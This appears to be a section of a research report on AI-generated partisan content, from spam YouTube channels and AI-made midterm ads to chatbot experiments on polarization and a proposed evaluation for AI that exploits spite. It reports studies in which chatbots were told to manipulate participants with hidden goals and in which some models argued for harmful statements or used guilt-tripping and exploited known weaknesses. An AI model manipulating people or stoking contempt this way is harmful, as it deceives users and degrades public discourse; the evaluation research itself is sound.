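The ghost creators were unusually careful, and less careful versions of what they did are much more common. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, 2026), published a month before the investigation, described channels that used AI narration and stock footage to claim that states run by Democrats were collapsing economically. One falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California, and Trump shared two of that channel's clips. Another channel combined a story about a Wells Fargo branch closing in Iowa with one about the bank's new office in Florida. It claimed in the video's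 title that California's governor was "SHOCKED" that Wells Fargo was moving to Florida with $16 billion, and the video drew nearly 300,000 views.

The office of California Governor Gavin Newsom says it helped YouTube identify more than 700 accounts that the company removed between January and August 2026. Many posted AI-made content that Newsom's team considered false or highly misleading.

People watch stories like these for different reasons, and the operator earns the same either way. A Californian might watch the Wells Fargo video because she banks there, while a Texan might watch it because he likes to hear that California is failing.

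More than 20% of the videos that YouTube shows to new users are low-quality AI content, according to a video-editing company that Tani cites, but politics makes up only a small part of AI-made engagement bait. If partisan contempt were by far the easiest way to hold people's attention, spammers would probably use it more. However, platforms watch political content more closely, which may deter some spammers.

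On TikTok, AI-generated presenters deliver the same kind of material. A *New York Times* investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, found at least 304 accounts whose presenters praised "America First" policies and attacked the "radical left". Some accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and individual posts reached over half a million views. The co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post costs $1 to $3 to make and said that one person could easily run all the accounts.

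Canada had a similar wave after its April 2025 election. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* analysed 771 videos from 42 YouTube channels that posed as Canadian news outlets. By DFRLab's sentiment scores, which it cautions are approximate, the scripts described Mark Carney, the Liberal prime minister, less favourably than the conservative politicians Pierre Poilievre and Danielle Smith. The videos had more than five million views before YouTube suspended most of the channels.

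Two of the Canadian titles show how hard it is to isolate spite in ordinary political content. One began "Pierre WINS Big in Recount" and ended "Liberals FUME!" The other was "Mark Carney MELTS DOWN as Pierre Poilievre WINS Recount". Both offered a Conservative viewer his own side's victory and the other side's misery, so a click could come from either a positive a or a negative b in the utility formula. A publisher could learn which motive drew more viewers by posting the same video under two titles, one with only the victory and one with only the misery.

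The videos also raised doubts about elections, probably by accident in some cases. Seventeen of them reported missing or surplus ballots in Vancouver South, a district that no longer existed under that name. DFRLab suspects the AI writing the scripts may have made the incident up. False claims like this could change what viewers believe about an election even if they watched only to see Liberals lose, but nobody surveyed the viewers. According to The Decoder, a survey in Japan after a similar wave of fake videos and messages found that 51.5% of respondents believed them, but that figure doesn't show how respondents felt toward the parties.

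### How much of it comes from governments?

People who come across this material often suspect a political motive. People close to Newsom privately wondered whether a foreign power was trying to damage his chances of becoming president, and Riddance's researchers at first suspected a political group. In the ghost-creator case, Tani found that the material came from a young man who wanted views.

No one has established who runs the TikTok accounts. TikTok says it saw "zero indication of covert influence operations", only spammers seeking engagement. But the *New York Times* found clusters of accounts with identical language, profile pictures and sound effects, and some of the accounts followed each other. That shows coordination, but coordination is useful to both spammers and governments.

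Governments have tried to use the technology. In a review of the 2024 American elections, the Social Science Research Council mentions Russian attempts to interfere using generative AI, as well as a campaign to manipulate Americans who supported Ukraine. It concludes that many predicted threats did not appear in large volumes and that generative AI did not affect the outcomes. It also lists a robocall that imitated President Biden and urged people not to vote in a primary. The robocall was an attempt to change what people did by deceiving them, not by making them despise anyone.

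State-backed campaigns would be weaker evidence than spam about which motives are easiest to exploit. A spammer has to stop making videos that nobody watches, but a government can fund unpopular propaganda for years, so its choice of content depends less on what audiences reward.

### Is anyone doing this to Republicans?

The anti-Trump channel in the ghost-creator network used the same formula against the right, and at least one such video drew a six-figure audience. Almost all the other documented cases favour the right. The *New York Times* found no left-wing equivalent of the TikTok influencers.

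Some of that imbalance may come from who was looking. Newsom's office searched for attacks on Newsom and reported them to YouTube. Semafor's first report, which drew heavily on his staff, caught the attention of Riddance's researchers. A network that attacked Republican governors as heavily might have gone unnoticed for longer, particularly if its targets complained less. The TikTok finding is harder to dismiss this way, because investigators there could have noticed both kinds of account.

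Even a real imbalance in supply would not mean that Republicans are more spiteful. When Fetchenhauer and colleagues let people harm a political opponent for free, Democrats and Republicans did so about equally often. The age and sex of YouTube's political audience, the number of competing channels and Trump's habit of sharing such clips could each make attacks on Democrats more profitable, even if b were the same for both parties.

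### AI-made ads in the midterms

Campaigns want votes and donations instead of advertising revenue, and they can pay for an audience that ghost creators have to attract. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of AI-made ads for the 2026 elections in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It updated the figures in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter.

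| Count published | AI-made ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May (Wesleyan) | 33 | $19.7 million | – | – | – |
| September (Wesleyan) | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October (Wesleyan) | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |
| November (Poynter) | – | $187 million | 90% | – | – |

*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) is the source of the October details and also reports that Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 elections. Despite the increase, $187 million is only about 1.6% of the $11.6 billion that an advertising tracker expected all political advertisers to spend, according to TV Technology's *2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend*.

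The jump in the Republican share between October and November looks suspicious. Raising Wesleyan's figure from 81% to 90% would have taken about 200 more ads in the last weeks of the campaign, all of them Republican. More likely, the two counts classified ads differently. In both counts, Republicans made the great majority of the ads.

Wesleyan's researchers say their totals are certainly too low. They find AI-made ads through news reports, disclaimers and AI visuals, and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI use. This method probably distorts the other columns too. Ads with disclaimers are easier to find, so the true disclosure rate may be lower than 27%. Shocking ads get more news coverage, so the list may contain too many deepfakes, videos that show people doing or saying things they never did.

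Republicans' lead may stem more from their willingness to use AI than from their taste for attacks. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs, and with few exceptions the party was not using AI in ads in the spring. Democrats who did try it could face trouble from their own side, as Andrew Cuomo had when he used AI ads against Mamdani in the New York mayoral race.

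### How many of the ads were attacks?

Wesleyan's September release divides the ads by sponsor and disclosure but not by tone. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported in June that campaigns used AI "almost exclusively" in attack ads, but gave no count. In the best-known example, the conservative group Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for a campaign against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. It showed an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the online ad drew millions of views.

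Republicans also used AI to place their opponents next to Hillary Clinton or Ocasio-Cortez, according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). This technique attaches the contempt viewers already feel for a famous Democrat to a candidate they may know little about. It long predates AI, but a campaign no longer needs a photograph of the two people together.

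Some AI ads glorified a candidate instead of attacking an opponent. Amos (2026), in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*, describes California ads that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor, as a gladiator. Both men lost. Candidates also used AI to mock opponents from their own party during the Texas primaries, The Texas Tribune reported.

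### Did the ads work?

AI-made ads didn't sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans made most of the ads and lost heavily, and Talarico won his race despite being one of the year's most deepfaked candidates. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

Election results can't show whether the ads helped, though, because Republicans might have lost by more or by less without them. If AI ads are about as effective as the ordinary ones that Coppock and colleagues tested, their effect would be too small to distinguish from that of everything else that happened in the campaign.

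Greenwood describes a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation in which 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Attackers usually become less popular anyway, and an AI-made attack gives viewers one more reason to object. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, suggested that Ken Paxton, a Texas Republican, had taken an unnecessary risk for this reason and would probably have done better to let "the quotes speak for themselves".

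But people may enjoy an ad that they would condemn in a survey. In the same article, Cailin O'Connor, who studies how people form beliefs, pointed out that a fake can have an emotional impact even on voters who recognize it as fake. This is especially plausible for ridicule, because a viewer can laugh at Talarico without thinking he really sang the song, and labeling the video as AI-made would not spoil the joke. An expert quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* said research suggests that disclaimers don't stop false ads from persuading voters either.

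### Uses that outsiders can't count

Campaigns also use AI in ways that are less visible than ads. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 83% of political professionals said they used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. One use is writing fundraising emails. These go mostly to supporters, so they suit an appeal to spite better than a television ad that undecided voters will also see. Wesleyan's count doesn't include these emails.

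Republican strategists also use AI to simulate how voters will react to events such as the Iran war and to scan social media for changes in opinion, Axios reported in April. El and Zou trained models on the choices of simulated voters, and a campaign that uses simulated reactions to pick its messages does something similar, even if no one retrains a model. One operative expected AI agents to start calling voters to persuade them to support Republican candidates. A campaign that recorded those calls would learn which lines kept people talking and which got them to donate, and it would not have to publish the results.

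## Can AI make partisans warmer toward the other side?

AI can make partisans warmer toward the other side, but so far only briefly. In the most successful experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot that spoke for the other party made people 4 to 12 degrees warmer toward that party's supporters on the feeling thermometer. Almost none of the gain remained a week or a month later. Chatbots that argue for moderate policies have had less effect on feelings, even when they changed opinions.

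### A conversation with the other party's chatbot

Contact between members of hostile groups tends to reduce prejudice, but partisans often avoid it. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot as a substitute in five studies with 3,960 American partisans. They instructed it to answer as a typical Democrat or Republican, and people from the opposing party talked to it.

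In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes finding out what the other side thinks about environmental policy. Their average warmth toward the other side rose by 4.3 degrees, from about 29 to 34. Roughly half became warmer, and most of the rest didn't change. The study had no control group, so a pleasant chat about any topic might have produced the same rise.

A second study ruled that out. It randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a Republican chatbot, argue with a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better, or play Space Invaders. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot then rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees, compared with 17.0 after the argument about pets and 17.1 after the game.

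Lira Luttges and colleagues think the chatbots worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. On a five-point scale of concern for the environment, Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.2, but the real average was 3.7. The Republican chatbot's answers came to 3.1. This also understated Republicans' concern, but by less than the Democrats' guesses did, so talking to the chatbot made Democrats more accurate. Democrats whose beliefs improved more also tended to warm more toward Republicans.

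That can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans also became warmer, even though they had judged Democrats fairly accurately to begin with. Their gains in warmth were also unrelated to any gains in accuracy. Charm may have helped in the later studies, where the researchers told the chatbots to have a sense of humour, emphasize shared values and admit where their own side gets things wrong, which few real partisans do when they argue.

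### Does the warmth change behaviour, and does it last?

Another of the five studies tested behaviour. After five minutes with either an out-party chatbot or the one that argued about pets, 1,069 partisans had to choose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and writing about their own death for three minutes. They then had to do the task they chose. Among those who had talked to the out-party chatbot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others.

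The last study followed 1,104 Democrats for a week. Right after a five-minute chat, those who had talked to the Republican chatbot were 9.75 degrees warmer toward Republicans than the control group. A week later the difference was 1.03 degrees, which could be due to chance. When Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled this result with a follow-up of the Space Invaders study, they found a small lasting effect, mostly among the more extreme partisans.

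### Cooling people toward their own party

Partisans expect their own side to agree with them and the other side to disagree. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used chatbots to break that expectation. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to pick an issue, write down their opinion and discuss it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly varied the party the chatbot spoke for and, separately, whether it agreed with the participant.

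The table compares three of the resulting versions with the fourth, an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party. The two approximate figures follow from the others in the same row.

| Chatbot | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −1.0 | +4.3 | −5.3 |
| Own party, disagrees | −2.3 | about +0.8 | −3.1 |
| Other party, disagrees | about −0.7 | +2.3 | −3.0 |

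The chatbot from the participant's own party narrowed the gap between feelings toward the two parties mainly by making people like their own side less, and it did little to improve feelings toward opponents. A researcher who reported only affective polarization would still count this as a success. In the utility formula, it looks more like a fall in a, the weight on the in-party's payoff, than a rise in b, the weight on the out-party's payoff, so someone who wanted the out-party to suffer would presumably still want that.

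The result for the disagreeing out-party chatbot is doubtful. The researchers had told all the chatbots to stay civil, and only 63% of the people who talked to this one realized that it disagreed with them. When the analysis included only participants who had understood their chatbot's position, the disagreeing chatbot's effect on out-party warmth fell to 0.7 degrees, which could be due to chance. The effect of the agreeing out-party chatbot rose slightly, to 5.0 degrees.

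At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered a follow-up survey that the researchers presented as an unrelated study. None of the differences in warmth remained. The conversations also hadn't changed support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices, although so few participants supported these that support had little room to fall.

### Changing opinions without changing feelings

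A chatbot can bring people's views closer together without making them like each other more. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had 811 Americans spend up to six minutes discussing aid to Ukraine. One chatbot argued for keeping aid at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale, and another encouraged people in the opinion they already had. The first moved participants about 0.4 points closer to the midpoint than the second did, and a significant difference remained a month later. Participants also said they understood people with very different opinions better, but they didn't rate those people any more warmly on a feeling thermometer.

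In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared a chatbot with human persuaders and a written list of arguments. Participants rated opponents slightly higher after talking with the chatbot, but the increase was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Participants then divided a dollar with someone from the other side of the issue. They gave away 20 to 25 cents on average, whichever treatment they received.

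That is the only one of these experiments that let participants give money to an opponent, and none let them pay to harm one. A rise in warmth therefore doesn't show that spite fell. In Fetchenhauer and colleagues' nastiness game, fewer people harmed an opponent after watching a film about friendships across party lines. That gives some reason for hope, but nobody seems to have tried the same test with a chatbot.

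A chatbot's style of arguing may affect people's feelings toward those who disagree with them more than it affects their opinions. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments in which chatbots argued with 1,035 Americans against the view each participant held most strongly. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the participant's points and asked questions. Compared with a chat about firefighters, both made opinions less extreme by about the same amount. But people who talked to the attentive chatbot felt 0.23 standard deviations warmer toward those who disagreed with them than the firefighter group did, and 0.55 warmer than the blunt chatbot's group did.

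Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked whether people learn more from defending their own view or from playing devil's advocate. They had 469 Americans each argue an assigned position against a chatbot that took the opposite one, while another 58 wrote essays alone. With the chatbot, defending one's own view narrowed the gap between ratings of allies and opponents by 0.21 standard deviations more than playing devil's advocate did. Classroom research, by contrast, favours playing devil's advocate.

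The probable reason is that people who defended their own view heard the other side's case from the chatbot, while the devil's advocates heard a fluent defence of what they already believed. Overall, arguing with the chatbot did not reduce hostility detectably more than writing an essay, though 58 essay writers are too few to rule out a modest advantage. Two weeks later, the improvement among those who had defended their own view had disappeared, but the second session dealt with a new issue, so they were not rating quite the same opponents.

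### The effects on one scale

Three of the teams report results that can be expressed on the 100-degree thermometer. Walter's participants rated people with a very different opinion on the issue, while the others rated the opposing party's side.

| Conversation | Compared with | Right afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, 10 minutes, both parties | Participants' earlier ratings | +4.3 | – |
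| Lira Luttges and colleagues, 10 minutes, Democrats | Argument about pets | +12.2 | No detectable difference after a week |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, 5 minutes, Democrats | Argument about pets | +9.8 | +1.0 after a week (could be chance) |
| Kim and colleagues, out-party chatbot that agreed | In-party chatbot that agreed | +4.3 | +0.5 after four weeks or more (could be chance) |
| Walter, 6 minutes on Ukraine | Chatbot that encouraged existing views | No detectable difference | – |

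Most of these gains look large compared with the shifts of 2 to 2.5 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues produced by moving hostile posts up or down people's feeds on X. But the comparison unfairly favors the chatbots, which had the full attention of people paid to talk to them, whereas X users came across the hostile posts while scrolling.

Piccardi and colleagues also waited longer, taking their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, while the chatbot studies asked for ratings within minutes. No one measured the chatbots' effect a day later, and much of it may have faded by then.

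Some of the immediate gain may have causes other than a change in feeling. A Democrat who has just spent ten minutes asking about Republicans' views can guess why the next question is about Republicans, and may give the answer the researchers seem to want. For this sort of reason, Kim and colleagues treat their immediate results as upper limits on any lasting change. The Democrat may also be thinking of ordinary Republicans instead of Republican politicians. Kingzette found that people rate a party's ordinary members higher than its politicians, and a chatbot that talks like a reasonable neighbour could bring ordinary members to mind. Her rating may drop by the following week if she is thinking of politicians again.

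### Few people would seek this out

People usually have to be willing to talk to the other side for a conversation to happen, whereas they see hostile posts without asking to. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured how much partisans wanted to avoid such conversations. They repeatedly offered 608 partisans a choice between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for a varying length of time, which they adjusted until the two options seemed equally bad. On average, participants considered three minutes with a human opponent as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, and three minutes with an AI opponent as bad as 5.06 minutes.

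These averages exaggerate the chatbot's advantage for most people. The medians were 3.38 minutes for a human and 3.00 for an AI, so the typical participant disliked the two about equally, and thought three minutes with the chatbot would be about as unpleasant as three minutes contemplating death. The averages differ because a minority were especially keen to avoid a real opponent. A chatbot might reach some of those people.

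Kim and colleagues' participants were also most satisfied with the chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, and the versions that broke their expectations lowered their trust in AI. A company that trained its chatbot on user ratings would therefore have little reason to offer such conversations, but some civic groups do. Walter mentions Braver Angels, an American nonprofit whose members can practise difficult political conversations with AI characters, though people who join a group devoted to reducing polarization are probably not the most hostile.

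A made-up example shows how much reach matters. If a chatbot makes its users 10 degrees warmer and 2% of partisans try it, average warmth rises by 0.2 degrees. A feed that makes its readers 2 degrees colder would cancel that gain if it reached 10% of partisans. If nine-tenths of the chatbot's effect fades within a week while the feed keeps running, the feed would need to reach only 1% to cancel what remains.

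AI can also make politics friendlier without people seeking it out. Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds slightly narrowed the gap between users' ratings of the two parties over six months. Wang and colleagues found that Reddit comments also became less hostile after ChatGPT's release, but hostility fell between allies as well as between opponents, which suggests that people became more polite in general rather than fonder of the other party.

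### Could the same method raise hostility?

AI could probably also make partisans more hostile toward the other side, but no one appears to have tested this directly. Walter suggests that malicious actors could use chatbots to increase polarization, but did not test the idea. None of the five research teams instructed a chatbot to make people despise their opponents.

Hruschka and Appel's two comparisons imply that people who talked to their blunt chatbot ended up roughly 0.3 standard deviations colder toward those who disagreed with them than people who had chatted about firefighters. They conclude that chatbots like this "could fuel polarization". They measured attitudes right after the conversation, so the effect may have faded as quickly as the warmth did elsewhere.

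This suggests that someone could stir up hostility by running obnoxious chatbots that pose as the other side. But participants were reacting to an opponent who wouldn't listen, and the conversation didn't invite them to enjoy seeing opponents suffer. An AI that exploited spite would more likely speak as an ally and encourage contempt for absent opponents. Kim and colleagues' in-party chatbots spoke as allies, but the ones that disagreed with people made them cooler toward their own party after a few polite exchanges.

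A chatbot could also worsen people's false beliefs about their opponents instead of correcting them, by describing opponents as even more extreme than people already think they are. Any contempt this created might last longer than the warmth in these experiments, because the news and social media would give people new reasons for it every day. So far there is no evidence either way.

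## How could an evaluation detect an AI that exploits spite?

No published evaluation seems to test directly whether an AI exploits spite, but researchers could build one largely from existing tests. Google DeepMind has measured how often a model manipulates people and how much it changes their beliefs and actions. Other teams have tested whether models agree to argue for harmful things. But these tests don't compare motives or measure whether readers become more willing to harm their opponents.

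### The most complete manipulation test so far

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering three subjects (public policy, investing and health) in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned them to learn from one of three sources:

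- a chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques
- a chatbot with a hidden goal, no instructions to manipulate, and orders not to deceive anyone or invent information
- one-sided information cards, with no AI involved

Participants could then act on their opinion. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus worth $3 in the United States.

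A separate LLM checked every chatbot reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning
- making people doubt those around them, including institutions such as the media
- making people doubt their own perception or memory
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Only one of the cues, "othering and maligning", concerns hostility toward an out-group. It means dividing people into an in-group and an out-group, and either attributing bad qualities to the out-group or blaming it unfairly. It was one of the three most common cues, along with appeals to fear and appeals to guilt.

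Even so, counting this cue would be a poor way to measure appeals to partisan spite. In a conversation about health insurance for the poor, the out-group might be officials or people who claim benefits rather than a political party. A message could also appeal to spite without maligning anyone, for example by describing how miserable the other side will be on election night.

The table gives the policy results for all three groups.

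| | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Switched sides, among people who started out opposed | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Moved at least halfway to full agreement, among everyone else | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

### Why more manipulation didn't mean more persuasion

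Because the extra cues brought no detectable gain in persuasion, Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to measure propensity and efficacy separately.

One possible reason is that some cues help a chatbot influence people and others hinder it, so a total count mixes the two. When conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or to act, but they were more likely to change their beliefs when conversations contained othering and maligning or made them doubt those around them.

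This is the only direct evidence from a chatbot experiment that hostility toward an out-group goes with more persuasion, and it is weak. The researchers did not randomly assign the cues or correct for the number of comparisons they made. The chatbot may have maligned the out-group mostly when talking to people who were already changing their minds. Lin and colleagues' analysis of anger had the same problem.

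Both chatbots could also rely on ordinary arguments. Even the one instructed to manipulate used no manipulative cues in about 70% of its replies, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that much of the persuasive effect comes from dense information.

The studies may also have been too small to detect the effect of extra manipulation. Only about 500 people in each chatbot group started out opposed. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 9 percentage points or more, so manipulation could have added several points to the 46% without producing a significant result.

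The results also varied by subject. In the health studies, 55% of people who started out opposed switched after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% for the other chatbot and 46% for the cards. In the investing studies, the figures were 65%, 62% and 35%. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on American partisans would be weak evidence about partisans elsewhere.

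User ratings would not have exposed the manipulation in the policy studies, where people rated the two chatbots' helpfulness at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5. Monitoring users for anger could even lead evaluators to suspect the wrong models, since people could easily enjoy reading an appeal to spite. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that the more effective manipulators tended to produce more positive feelings, while weaker ones drew more neutral or negative reactions and often hardened people's original views.

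### Will a model agree to try?

Some evaluations measure only whether a model will try to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, gave models 600 statements to argue for, ranging from harmless opinions to incitement to murder. One LLM played a user who disagreed, and another judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

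Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on later models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always did. Raising Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning setting from low to high, so that it reasoned longer before answering, cut its rate from about 90% to 25%. An evaluator who tried only one setting could badly misjudge a model.

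We can learn little about spite from these refusal rates. Contempt for a political party would probably count as controversial rather than clearly harmful, and several leading models in the 2025 test argued for controversial statements almost every time. Models also shouldn't refuse most political requests, since campaigns have a right to ask for persuasive messages. An evaluation needs to examine how a model persuades once it agrees to help.

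*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents PersuSafety, a test with 472 unethical persuasion tasks and 100 ethically neutral ones. A judge model scores each conversation from 0 to 2 on 15 unethical strategies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the unethical tasks, but used unethical strategies more heavily than most other models on the tasks it accepted. That comparison is imperfect because each model accepted a different set of tasks.

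Liu and colleagues also varied whether the model had information about the other person's weaknesses, such as being anxious or easily made to feel guilty. On neutral tasks, this information raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. A model that learned from a conversation how much someone despises the opposing political party might exploit that contempt in the same way.

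### What the rules require

As Akbulut and colleagues summarize it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". A voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues used a lower threshold for harm in their own studies, partly because they could not ethically cause serious harm to participants.

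Google's safety rules focus on severe harm too. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company added a category for models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers manipulation that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. Google runs early-warning tests before it first releases a new frontier model. If a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If it reaches that level, the model needs safeguards that reduce the risk to what Google considers acceptable before its public release.

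Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the critical level or the alert threshold for manipulation. The model was more effective than material made without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. Kowal and colleagues object that Google tested too few people to support that comparison. On one measure of belief change, the odds had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were too wide for the difference to be significant.

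A model that made a million readers slightly colder toward their opponents might break none of these rules, because it would not seriously harm any one reader. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory and focused on direct conversations between people and AI. Scripts like those the ghost creators read on YouTube would fall outside that focus, since viewers never talk to the model.

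### Letting the model choose its own method

A test for spite needs two stages. The first checks whether a model appeals to spite without being asked, and it does not need human participants. The second checks whether such appeals work.

Suppose the model's task is to persuade a party's supporters to donate $10 to a voter-registration drive. Its instructions state the goal and supply a fixed set of facts, but don't mention tone or emotion. Lin and colleagues' American prompts would be unsuitable because they told the chatbots to be positive and respectful.

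Judges then answer three yes-or-no questions about each message. Does it invite the reader to enjoy the other side's loss or suffering? Does it describe a threat from the other side? Does it describe a benefit for the reader's own side? Yes-or-no questions are best because Kowal and colleagues found that an LLM judge could usually tell whether a message was persuasive, but not how persuasive it was. On a 100-level scale, the judge did little better than chance and chose 85 far too often.

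The evaluator repeats the task with different information about the reader. One profile leaves out feelings, another describes a loyal volunteer, and a third describes someone who loves to see the other party humiliated. If a model uses contempt only with the third reader, it is exploiting that reader's spite. The evaluator should also vary the reasoning setting, which mattered a lot for Gemini 3 Pro, and add a deadline or a fundraising target. In Liu and colleagues' test, that kind of pressure raised GPT-4o's average use of unethical strategies on neutral tasks from 0.24 to 0.29.

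The evaluation should also run every request twice, swapping only the names of the parties. If 12% of messages to Democrats contained contempt and 4% of messages to Republicans did, the 8% average would hide a large difference. Swapping the names in finished messages also shows whether a judge is biased, for example by objecting to "Republicans will be in tears" but not to "Democrats will be in tears." Swapping names works best with invented candidates, because a real scandal belongs to only one party.

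A few dozen conversations are not enough. Even if an evaluator finds no contempt in 300 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

### Testing whether spite works on people

The second stage compares how human participants respond to appeals to different motives. The same model writes hopeful, threatening and spiteful versions of the donation request, plus a plain one that only lists the facts. All four are about the same length, and other people rate the writing to check that the model was equally skillful in each.

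A week beforehand, participants answer questions about their beliefs, rate the out-party on the feeling thermometer, and make a small money-burning choice. They then read one of the four messages, chosen at random, and decide whether to donate real money. Finally, they repeat the earlier measures.

In the money-burning choice, a participant can pay to destroy $1 of a bonus meant for a supporter of the other party. The price ranges from nothing to 25 cents. Partisan experiments have not yet varied the price this way. Someone who pays 10 cents but refuses to pay 25 has a b between −0.10 and −0.25 in the utility formula. Participants also make the same choice about a supporter of their own party and about a stranger, which shows how much of the burning is unrelated to politics.

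The combination of results matters more than any one of them.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The spiteful message raises the most money, mainly from people who had already paid to harm opponents | The model is exploiting existing spite |
| The spiteful message raises the most money, but equally from everyone | Something else about the message works, such as anger or humour |
| The spiteful and threatening messages raise the same amount from the same people | Fear of the other side may explain both |
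| Donations don't change, but more people burn opponents' money | The model is creating spite without gaining from it |
| The hopeful message raises as much or more | Spite is not easier to exploit for this act |

The fourth result is easy to miss, because a campaign that tracked only donations would conclude that the message had failed and might never learn that it had made readers more willing to hurt people.

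### How many people would this take?

The size of the experiment depends on the smallest effect that matters. Piccardi and colleagues shifted feelings by a little over 2 degrees when they changed people's feeds on X, so 2 degrees is a reasonable target. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. If it is 22 degrees, then

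n = 2 × 7.84 × 484 / 4 ≈ 1,900

The study needs far fewer people if participants also give the same rating beforehand. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier one accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the later one. The remaining 36% is noise, so each group needs about 680 people. Testing four messages would take about 2,700 people in total, which a large AI company could easily recruit.

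Other questions take more people:

| What the test should detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| 2-degree difference in warmth, no earlier rating | 1,900 per message |
| 2-degree difference in warmth, with an earlier rating | 680 per message |
| Rise from 34% to 38% in people who harm an opponent for free | 2,250 per message |
| Spiteful people cool by 2 degrees more than others do, with an earlier rating | 7,300 for two messages |

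The last row assumes that a quarter of participants are spiteful, close to the top of the range found in the games. The question in that row needs the most participants, but it is also the most important because it distinguishes an AI that exploits spite from one that is merely persuasive. Researchers could reduce the total to about 5,500 by using the earlier money-burning choice to recruit equal numbers of spiteful and other participants.

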